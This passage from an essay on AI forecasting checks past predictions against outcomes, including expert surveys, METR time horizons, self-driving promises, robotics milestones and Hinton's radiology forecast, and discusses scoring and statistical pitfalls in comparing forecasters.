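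The six milestones that happened despite a rounded forecast of 10% account for 71% of the total penalty. Five involve language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no agreed answer, and explaining how a game-playing system chose its moves. The sixth is making a video from a photograph. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. An overall error near zero can therefore hide large errors in opposite directions, which is a problem for anyone who uses one field to forecast another.

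Levermore acknowledged the other weaknesses. He had to judge many milestones himself, and thought the true number achieved could be from 7 to 15. He counted only public results, so he may have missed milestones that labs had achieved in private. He also warned that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

Some of his answers would be different today. He published two weeks before GPT-4 came out, and listed writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks as not yet achieved. He also listed proving and generating top mathematical theorems as not achieved, which was clearly right at the time. The 2016 researchers gave that milestone a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within 50. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September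 2026, one of seven maths questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years.

Respondents to a later survey also seem to have been far too cautious about mathematics. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted that an unsolved problem of this kind would be solved in about 2054. If the September 2026 solution is confirmed, their forecast was about 27 years too late for an event less than two years away.

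Ten years on, the 2016 survey also allows a much better test than Levermore had. By mid-2026, the researchers' 50% dates had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, compared with eight when he scored them. Rescoring all the milestones would show whether the experts' errors on language and on physical tasks still cancel out.

### Testing trend extrapolation in 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecast, described in the first section, is a cleaner test of trend extrapolation. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, explains why a new model's result in February made her median of 24 hours look too low. METR's tests then included 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

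That correction was probably too large. If the best models were at about 40 hours in November, they would need another 1.3 doublings to reach 100, but at the latest doubling time they would complete only about 0.4 in the last six weeks of the year. Her original forecast was not clearly wrong, because she had given a 20% chance to more than 40 hours.

The pure extrapolation correctly assumed exponential growth but underestimated its speed. Its forecast of somewhat under 20 hours was too low by about a factor of two, which is only one doubling, or less than four months of progress at the current pace.

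In August, Cotra checked ten other forecasts for 2026. She had given five tasks an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and five harder ones a 20% chance, so she expected about five successes in all. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the results as of mid-August:

| Subject | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Done: finished a Pokémon game | Not done: play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player |
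| Logistics | Unclear: organise a child's birthday party | Not done: organise a wedding |
| Video | Close: make a coherent four-minute film | Not done: make a ten-minute film of festival quality |
| Designing games | Probably done: a basic visual novel | Not done: ten hours of high-quality play |
| Mathematics | Done: solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Arguably done: write a paper for a top journal |

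Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with maths furthest ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. But about four successes by August is quite compatible with five by December, so her probabilities may still prove well calibrated. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Running a clinic or a household is more like organising a wedding, which involves weeks of dealing with caterers and guests, than like solving an olympiad problem.

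Her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue, according to an earlier post on Planned Obsolescence.

### Forecasters who expected progress too soon

Not everyone underestimates AI, although this is a common claim. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025 roughly a year ahead, among whom Cotra came third.

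| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were unusually confident in fast progress. Most of them heard about the survey through X or an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two benchmarks, though too optimistic for a third benchmark. They were furthest off on revenue, which depends on customers' behavior as well as the models' abilities.

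*AI 2027*, a scenario that described very rapid progress from 2025 onwards, was too early on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario with a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They got about 0.65 for the quantitative predictions, and raised it to about 0.75 in July 2026. At a pace of 0.75, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead takes 16. Unlike a plain timing error, the multiplier can be calculated before a predicted event happens, using partial progress such as three-quarters of the predicted gain on a benchmark.

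Todd found the opposite error in his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. He attributes the error to placing his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial, though on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

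Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as the most pessimistic groups over the past 18 months, followed by AI experts. He found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. There is no track record yet to support extending timelines by the same amount for robots and medicine, where leaders of different companies are making the promises.

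### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. Most surveys ask different people each time, so a change in the answers could come from a change in the group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the panel as a three-year project. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The questions range from benchmark scores to robotics and medicine.

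In April and May 2026, the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took both surveys:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
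| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' average answer changed the most and nearly caught up with the experts'. Individual participants changed their answers in both directions, though, with 15% raising theirs by more than one point and 11% lowering theirs by that much.

A forecast about METR's benchmark could be checked much sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete software tasks that take people about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

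The experts' forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. They may not have extrapolated deliberately, but their forecast matched the old trend, which had already changed. At the faster pace that ryan_greenblatt had found for 2025, the horizon would have reached about 5.6 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

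### A question that changed its meaning

The first version of the report misstated one of the panel's most quoted results. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The experts had actually been estimating what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Yarrow Bouchard first noticed the problem, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer, worked out how much it matters.

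An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance. If progress is rapid, she thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and she expects 85% of members to pick it. If it isn't, both figures are 20%. These numbers are close to titotal's, and the same beliefs lead to four different answers.

| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
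| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if the penalty is the squared error? | 35% |
| The same, if the penalty is the size of the error | 20% |

The panel uses squared error. On these assumptions, an expert who understood the question and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. Others probably misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, as at least one superforecaster said he had. Since nobody knows who read the question which way, there is no reliable way to convert the results back into probabilities of rapid progress.

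The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report but defended the design. It argued that there will be no objective way to judge in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", so it asked for a forecast of how many panellists will say it was, which can be scored. The institute also argued that one question among 18 has little effect on its main findings. Both points are fair. titotal suggested asking experts for their own probability as well as a forecast of the panel's answers, which would keep the scoring and show what experts believe.

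Bouchard's main objection matters more for robotics. Even the panel's "slow" scenario for 2030 includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, with occasional human help. Anyone who expected less had no slower option to choose, and the description might have made household robots seem like a safe assumption.

### Why so few questions can't rank the methods

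A method that looks better on a few dozen questions may simply have been lucky. To compare two methods, a forecaster can subtract their Brier scores on each question and see whether the average gap is large compared with its variation. For the usual 5% significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of questions needed is about

n = 7.8 × (s / d)²

where d is the average gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. If one method is better by 0.03 on average and the gaps vary by 0.2, the forecaster needs about 350 questions. The 2022 tournament had 38.

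Contests between AI systems and human forecasters have the same difficulty. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but a gap at least that large would appear about 93% of the time if the two were equally good. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes another comparison, whose own researchers said its 64 questions were too few to separate the two sides.

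Correlation makes the shortage worse. If the gaps on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions contain only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.1, 350 questions are worth about ten. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is also ten.

If the four AI results from 2022 were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, because the experts had given them higher probabilities. But all four depended largely on whether language models would improve quickly. If they count as one question, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

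A forecaster who wants to know whether trends or experts better predict progress in robotics and medicine should spread her questions across factors that can go wrong independently, such as gripper reliability, factory output, trial enrolment and FDA reviews. Fifty benchmark questions that all depend on the next general model would take longer to write, and she would learn less from them. She should also score every method on the same questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts in earlier tournaments, but that doesn't show they forecast better than the AI researchers who scored 0.21 in 2016, because the superforecasters' questions may have been easier.

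## How forecasts about robots and self-driving cars turned out

For about a decade, car and technology executives have been promising self-driving cars within a few years. Those missed predictions are a large part of why forecasts about physical machines have a reputation for being too early. A forecaster who pushes back every robot date for this reason is assuming that forecasts of what robots can do in a test are also too early, not just forecasts of how soon companies can put them to use.

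Many of the events below still haven't happened, so we know only the minimum size of their timing errors. If someone expected an event at the end of 2021 and it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the error is −5 years or worse.

### Four physical milestones from 2016

The 2016 survey of AI researchers included three robot tasks and a question about truck driving. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the tasks and the median answers. Some researchers were asked for the year by which a task would reach a given probability of being feasible, and others for the probability by a given year. Both sets of answers include a probability for mid-2026, ten years after the survey.

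| Milestone | Chance by mid-2026, from those asked for years | Chance by mid-2026, from those asked for probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 90% | 55% | Not met on speed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions, without specialised hardware | 50% | 57.5% | Almost certainly not met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets, with a two-legged robot | 50% | 30% | Probably met |
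| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people | 50% | 50% | Not met |

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review found that laundry robots were still at least five to ten times slower than a person. Since the survey's definition of "feasible" gives a lab a year to build the system, a generous judge might wait until mid-2027 to rule on the laundry forecast. Assembling LEGO looks further off, because robots in the same review could position the planks of IKEA furniture but needed a person to drive the screws, and a large LEGO set has thousands of much smaller parts.

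Two-legged robots have probably passed the 5-kilometre race milestone. In April 2026 a humanoid from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, compared with a human record of about 57 minutes. At the robot's average pace, 5 kilometres would take about 12 minutes, which is faster than any person has run it. A strict judge could object that the robot ran a different distance and wasn't racing the fastest people.

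The truck driving question is harder to satisfy because it covers a whole occupation. Driverless trucks have carried freight on a few highway routes in Texas, but drivers also deal with snow, loading docks and breakdowns.

One of the four milestones was met, so the Brier score is 0.39 for the researchers asked for years and 0.34 for those asked for probabilities. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. But this is weak evidence that they were too optimistic. If the milestones were independent and the first group's probabilities were exactly right, we would still see one success or none about 16% of the time. For the second group's probabilities, the figure is about a third.

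### How later surveys moved the dates

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the laundry and LEGO questions (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They combined the answers in two ways, which gave quite different dates for a 50% chance that AI could do these tasks.

| Milestone | Combining method | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Median of individual curves' parameters | 2024 | 2026 |
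| Laundry | Average of individual probabilities | 2022 | 2025 |
| LEGO | Median of individual curves' parameters | 2035 | 2028 |
| LEGO | Average of individual probabilities | 2024 | 2026 |

The forecast date for laundry moved later under both methods. The date for LEGO moved seven years earlier under one method and two years later under the other, so it is unclear from the survey whether researchers had become more optimistic about LEGO. Each date comes from only about 30 to 36 people, and none of these changes is statistically significant.

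The wording also changed in ways the headline dates don't show. In 2019 a milestone had to be "achieved and made public" rather than just feasible, which should make the forecast dates later. The new LEGO question allowed specialised hardware, which should have the opposite effect.

The raw answers about laundry show a larger shift. Some researchers were asked how many years it would take for success at laundry to have an even chance. Their median answer was 5.5 years in 2016 and ten years in 2019, which moves the date from late 2021 to late 2029. Only 14 people answered in this format in 2016 and 19 in 2019, but the change was in the right direction and came before the original date had passed.

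Researchers became more optimistic again after ChatGPT came out. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts from the 2022 and 2023 surveys for 32 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey. The predicted dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Since more than a year had passed between the surveys, the average expected wait fell by over two years.

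In 2023, researchers thought there was at least an even chance that robots would be able to do laundry within ten years. They expected it to take 17 years before a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new home.

### Promises about self-driving cars

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse the speeds of different processes. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, though publicity can build within months. Widespread use typically takes another 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping an economy takes over 50 years.

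Brooks's estimate for software looks too slow for ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users within months, but it fits cars better. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2012 he rode along a California highway in a predecessor of today's Waymo cars. By 2026 he could take a Waymo taxi home in San Francisco, although it didn't drop him at his house. A forecaster who had expected driverless taxis everywhere soon after the 2012 ride would have mistaken a test result for evidence that widespread use was near.

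Many executives seem to have made this mistake. Brooks has tracked 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true by January 2026.

Tesla has continued to miss its own forecasts. In April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have over a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin in 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October 2025 Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year. By November the plan was to double the fleet to about 60. He had also promised service in six more metropolitan areas by the end of the year, but Tesla opened in none of them. In mid-2026, by Brooks's account, Tesla's taxis still had a person in a front seat or in a car following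 behind.

Waymo made smaller promises. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025, and did, bringing its total to five US cities. It then promised five more for 2026, and in the middle of that year Brooks still expected it to succeed. These forecasts covered less than two years, and Waymo had already opened in other cities, so they are little evidence of whether it could have predicted its progress a decade earlier.

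Waymo's expansion has also had setbacks. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests for human confirmation than the staff could answer promptly, and stopped taxis blocked intersections. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents. A forecast based only on how well the cars drive would miss delays like these.

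### Rodney Brooks's own predictions

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He concluded in January 2026 that they had held up well but were slightly too optimistic. He usually predicts that something will not happen before a given date, and only sometimes that it will happen by a given date.

A "no earlier than" forecast will be correct if progress is slow. Brooks predicted that before 2028 no company would deploy a robot to carry packages from a vehicle into a house, and no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In mid-2026 he marked both predictions as correct, having seen no convincing demonstration of either. But a forecast of "no earlier than 2100" would have been just as correct. These predictions can show that Brooks avoided the executives' mistake, but not that his dates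 were accurate.

His forecasts for laboratory versions are a little more informative. He expected that no lab would demonstrate the delivery robot before 2025, or a robot that could get around almost any US home, including its steps and clutter, before 2026. Neither had appeared by mid-2026, so he now thinks the home robot products he expected no earlier than 2030 and 2035 are "in real danger" of coming later. The latest dates he set were sometimes too early. He expected a major city somewhere in the world to ban human drivers from a substantial area by 2031, but now doubts that any will.

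Brooks was most clearly too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He predicted that no service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. He acknowledges that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco in 2024, eight years earlier. But he doesn't count his forecast as a full miss, because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do and passengers can't always choose exactly where to get out.

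The objection about drop-off points follows from Brooks's wording. The one about remote staff is harder to accept, because he allows remote help in his prediction that driverless taxis won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove that prediction wrong. If remote help is allowed in both predictions, Brooks was probably right about how slowly taxis would spread, but roughly eight years too pessimistic about when a good service would first exist.

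### A forecast of robot investment that was too low

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted in 2024 that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. One company, Figure, raised over $1 billion of that, but the 2025 total would have been higher than 2024's even without it.

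The report's writers still think they may have been right that humanoids lacked paying customers, but they wrongly assumed that investors would wait for those customers. Progress in general-purpose AI models had made general-purpose robots seem more plausible, so investors were willing to pay for years of development before seeing results. This is one way language model progress can affect robotics without directly improving any robot. The investment isn't evidence that the robots work, but it pays for data collection and factories, which could bring later milestones forward.

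### Which way the errors run

The table includes some forecasts from earlier sections. A negative error means that the forecaster expected progress too early.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Robots fold laundry at shop speed | 50% by late 2021 | Still too slow in February 2026 | About −3 years or worse, allowing a year for "feasible" |
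| AI researchers, 2016 | Two-legged robot beats the best runners | 50% by mid-2026 | Probably met by April 2026 | About 0 to +1 year |
| AI researchers, 2016 | LEGO and truck driving | 50% by mid-2026 | Not met | Slightly negative so far |
| METR's driving trend, 2025 | Tesla's miles per critical disengagement in June 2026 | About 620 | About 1,950 | Too low by a factor of three |
| Brooks, 2018 | Flexible driverless taxi service in part of a US city | Not before 2032 | San Francisco, 2024, with remote help | +8 years, if remote help is allowed |
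| Waymo, for 2025 | Service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Opened in 2025 | 0 |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Far short | −6 years or worse |
| Musk, October 2025 | 500 Tesla taxis in Austin | End of 2025 | About 60 planned | Too high by a factor of eight |
| State of AI, 2024 | Investment in humanoids | A decline from $1.4 billion | About $3 billion in 2025 | Too low by more than half |

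Forecasts of test results erred in both directions. Researchers' forecasts were too early for laundry and about right for the race, while the forecast based on the driving trend was much too slow. The designer of the humanoid tests described earlier also underestimated robots, which completed his tasks within months. Musk expected a first working service too early, and Brooks expected it too late. Promises of large fleets show the clearest pattern of forecasts being too early.

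Companies make most of those promises, so it's hard to separate the difficulty of building a fleet from the incentive to exaggerate. Promising a million cars can help executives raise money and attract customers, but a researcher gains nothing by predicting an early date in an anonymous survey. Waymo's short-term promises suggest that a company can forecast its own expansion fairly well, at least when it already runs the service and is planning the next few cities.

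The executives' 18 failed forecasts are also weaker evidence than 18 independent failures would be, because they all depended on how quickly cars would learn to drive safely without help. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 18 forecasts would be worth about two independent ones, using the formula from the previous section.

Selection bias makes the record look even worse. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis is in the table because it is famous, largely for failing so badly. Few people mention that Waymo opened in Atlanta on schedule. Brooks's list is better because its predictions date from before their outcomes were known, but he uses it to show how strong the hype was. A list of the most cautious forecasts about cars from 2017 would probably contain more errors like his own.

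Checking only forecasts whose dates have passed introduces another bias. In 2026, such a check would include every promise for 2020 but leave out Brooks's prediction for 2032, even though Waymo had already shown that date to be too late. A fair check also has to include forecasts for future dates when the predicted events have already happened.

The 2016 survey largely avoids these problems, because its organisers chose the milestones and published the answers before anyone knew the results. Its four physical milestones give only slight support to the idea that forecasts about machines set dates too early. A forecaster therefore has good reason to distrust a seller's promise of a million robots, but much less reason to choose a later date than a well-supported forecast gives for a robot passing a laundry test.

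### Forecasts that are still open

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a question the institute put to its expert panel about the share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles. The question counts only vehicles that can drive without a person ready to take over, at least within a limited area. Their share was about 0.27% in late 2024.

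| Forecast | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster Dan Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| Median expert | 7.3% | Not given in the interview |

Mayland started by assuming that the share would double every year. Doubling 0.27% three times gives 2.2%, and doubling it six times gives 17.3%. The experts' 7.3% requires the share to triple every year. He thinks they may have given too little weight to regulation and to the physical work of expanding from city to city. The question is a useful test because it covers a single stage, deployment. If the experts' forecast turns out to be too high, that will support the view that people who know AI well underestimate how long deployment takes.

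Using the median method, researchers in the 2019 survey also gave even odds to each of two events happening by late 2028. An autonomous vehicle would drive better than a typical person across a wide range of conditions, and a robot would assemble an IKEA chair faster than a typical person. The chair forecast looks too early, given how little of the job robots could do in February 2026.

Metaculus has newer questions about robots, many of them written by the forecaster exmateriae. These were the estimates in early December 2026:

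| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will a military deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one calendar year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |
| Will any organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
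| When will general-purpose robots first be capable of building a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a valuation above $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |

The 25% estimate for ground vehicles seems reasonable given the recent trend. According to the factors listed with the question, Ukraine deployed about 15,000 in 2025 and expected 30,000 in 2026. If the number keeps doubling every year, Ukraine will deploy 480,000 in 2030. Reaching a million without counting Russia would require the number to double about every nine and a half months.

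The house forecast is harder to reconcile with the surveys. Metaculus forecasters now expect robots to build a small house in about 2032, but in 2023, AI researchers didn't expect robots to be able to wire a new home until about 2040. Three years of progress since then could explain some of the gap, and the house might not need wiring. But only 16 people have answered the Metaculus question, so a few new forecasters could move its date by years.

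Household robots have the widest range of forecasts. Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who expects them in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take more robots than Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly make in a year by then. In a 2023 survey in the journal *PLOS ONE*, 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan estimated on average that 39% of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work could be automated within ten years. Their estimates were highest for grocery shopping, at 59%, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21%.

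The 39% forecast will be difficult to score. "Could be automated" might mean that a robot has done the chore once in a laboratory, or that a family can buy one that does it every day. It is also unclear whether online grocery ordering counts, since it already saves many people a trip to the shop without a robot. Somebody needs to decide which chores count, and at what stage of development, before the ten years are up, preferably without knowing which choice would favour the experts.

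## How forecasts about medical AI turned out

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast about medical AI in October 2016. He thought it would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, in five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed, so we can check the forecast against both dates.

### What Hinton said

At a Creative Destruction Lab conference on AI and business in Toronto, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. In *AI versus MD*, Mukherjee (2017) quotes him comparing radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

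Gans, an economist who was there, found the argument compelling at the time, and nobody else on stage objected. He now distinguishes Hinton's prediction about reading scans, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on what else radiologists do.

### Scoring the prediction about scans

Hinton didn't say what "do better than radiologists" meant, and the score depends heavily on how we read it.

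| Reading | Evidence | By October 2021 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats radiologists at spotting one condition in a test | CheXNet, for pneumonia, in 2017 | Right | Right |
| AI beats most radiologists at reading one kind of scan in a test | DAMO RADAR, for abdominal CT, in September 2026 | Wrong | Right, with under six weeks to spare |
| AI beats radiologists on hard cases of many kinds in a test | Radiology's Last Exam, 2026 | Wrong | Wrong on the main score, nearly right on accuracy |
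| AI reads most scans in hospitals without a radiologist | A few narrow products | Wrong | Wrong |

If "completely obvious" means 95%, Hinton's Brier score for the five-year date is 0.0025 on the first reading and 0.90 on the other three.

DAMO RADAR is the strongest evidence in his favour. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) reports that it checks CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 organs. On scans from 300 patients, it performed better on average than all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones. The radiologists saw only the images, whereas in a hospital they would usually also know the patient's symptoms and test results.

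According to the abstract of *RADAR*, the model learned from more than 400,000 CT examinations and doctors' reports on them, without hand-labelled images. A shortage of labelled scans was one reason to expect image reading to improve separately from language models. Hospitals already have written reports for huge numbers of scans, so that reason now carries less weight in future forecasts.

General-purpose models still do poorly on the hardest cases. In September 2025, radiologists got 83% right on the first version of Radiology's Last Exam, and the best model got about 30%. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported 51% for Google's new model, above trainees' 45%.

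The second version also grades confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" earns zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that, on 200 cases, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758. On accuracy alone, the best model almost matched the radiologists.

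If each right answer earned ten points, each wrong answer lost ten, and "I don't know" scored zero, a model that got 120 cases right and 80 wrong, always with full confidence, would score 400. If it had answered "I don't know" in half of the cases it got wrong, it would have scored 800 without getting any more diagnoses right. Better calibration could therefore close much of the remaining gap. Stronger general models have also come out since that test.

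### Scoring the advice to stop training radiologists

The advice has turned out much worse than the prediction. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May this year, 7,469 job postings were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital system, had grown by 55% by 2025.

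Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. A slightly older average, $520,000, was already 48% above the 2015 figure. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that period, so inflation accounts for most of the increase, but pay would probably have fallen in real terms if hospitals had needed fewer radiologists.

US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Training takes at least five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, they would have lost five years of new radiologists by now. At a little over 1,000 a year, that is more than 5,000 people, which would have made the present shortage far worse.

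The advice could still look better later, since someone who began training in 2017 may work until the 2050s. But official projections are for growth. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) cites a US government projection that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. These forecasts could also be wrong if AI starts reading scans on its own.

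### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, offers four explanations: narrow tools, legal liability, radiologists' other duties and rising demand for scans.

Most radiology models look for one condition on one kind of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of US scans. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data.

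Liability gives hospitals a reason to keep a doctor involved even when a model is accurate. Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers often cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR, an eye-disease test that the FDA allows to work without a doctor, has to provide liability cover itself. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, also pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation.

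A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. The figure may be too low for the many radiologists who now work remotely and mostly read scans.

Demand tends to rise when scans become quicker to read. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98% within a year. Digital systems spread through American hospitals in the same period, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

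A rough calculation combines the last two explanations. In the DAMO RADAR study, AI assistance cut radiologists' reading time by 30.7%. If reading takes 36% of the working day, that saves about 11% of the day. But radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If their other duties grew in proportion, total work would still be 11% higher than before, even with the time saved. For a radiologist who reads scans all day, total work would fall by 13% under the same assumptions.

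The narrow-tools explanation is weakening fastest of the four. Besides DAMO RADAR, NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026) describes another model that interprets abdominal CT scans and may predict the risk of some chronic diseases. But a broader model doesn't change who pays or who gets sued. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports that roughly half of US radiologists now use AI in some way, about the same as the 48% that Mousa cites from 2024.

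Some hospital leaders think the rules are the main obstacle to replacing radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. If he is right, the number of radiologists should fall soon after Medicare drops its requirement for a physician. If the number keeps growing, rising demand and radiologists' other duties were probably more important than the rules.

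Even then, hospitals would need people to take the scans. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market its size.

### How Hinton corrected his forecast

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had the direction right but the timing wrong. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that two months later he said he had been wrong by "about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. Tripling his original five years would move his date to about 2031, though he said he didn't mean exactly three.

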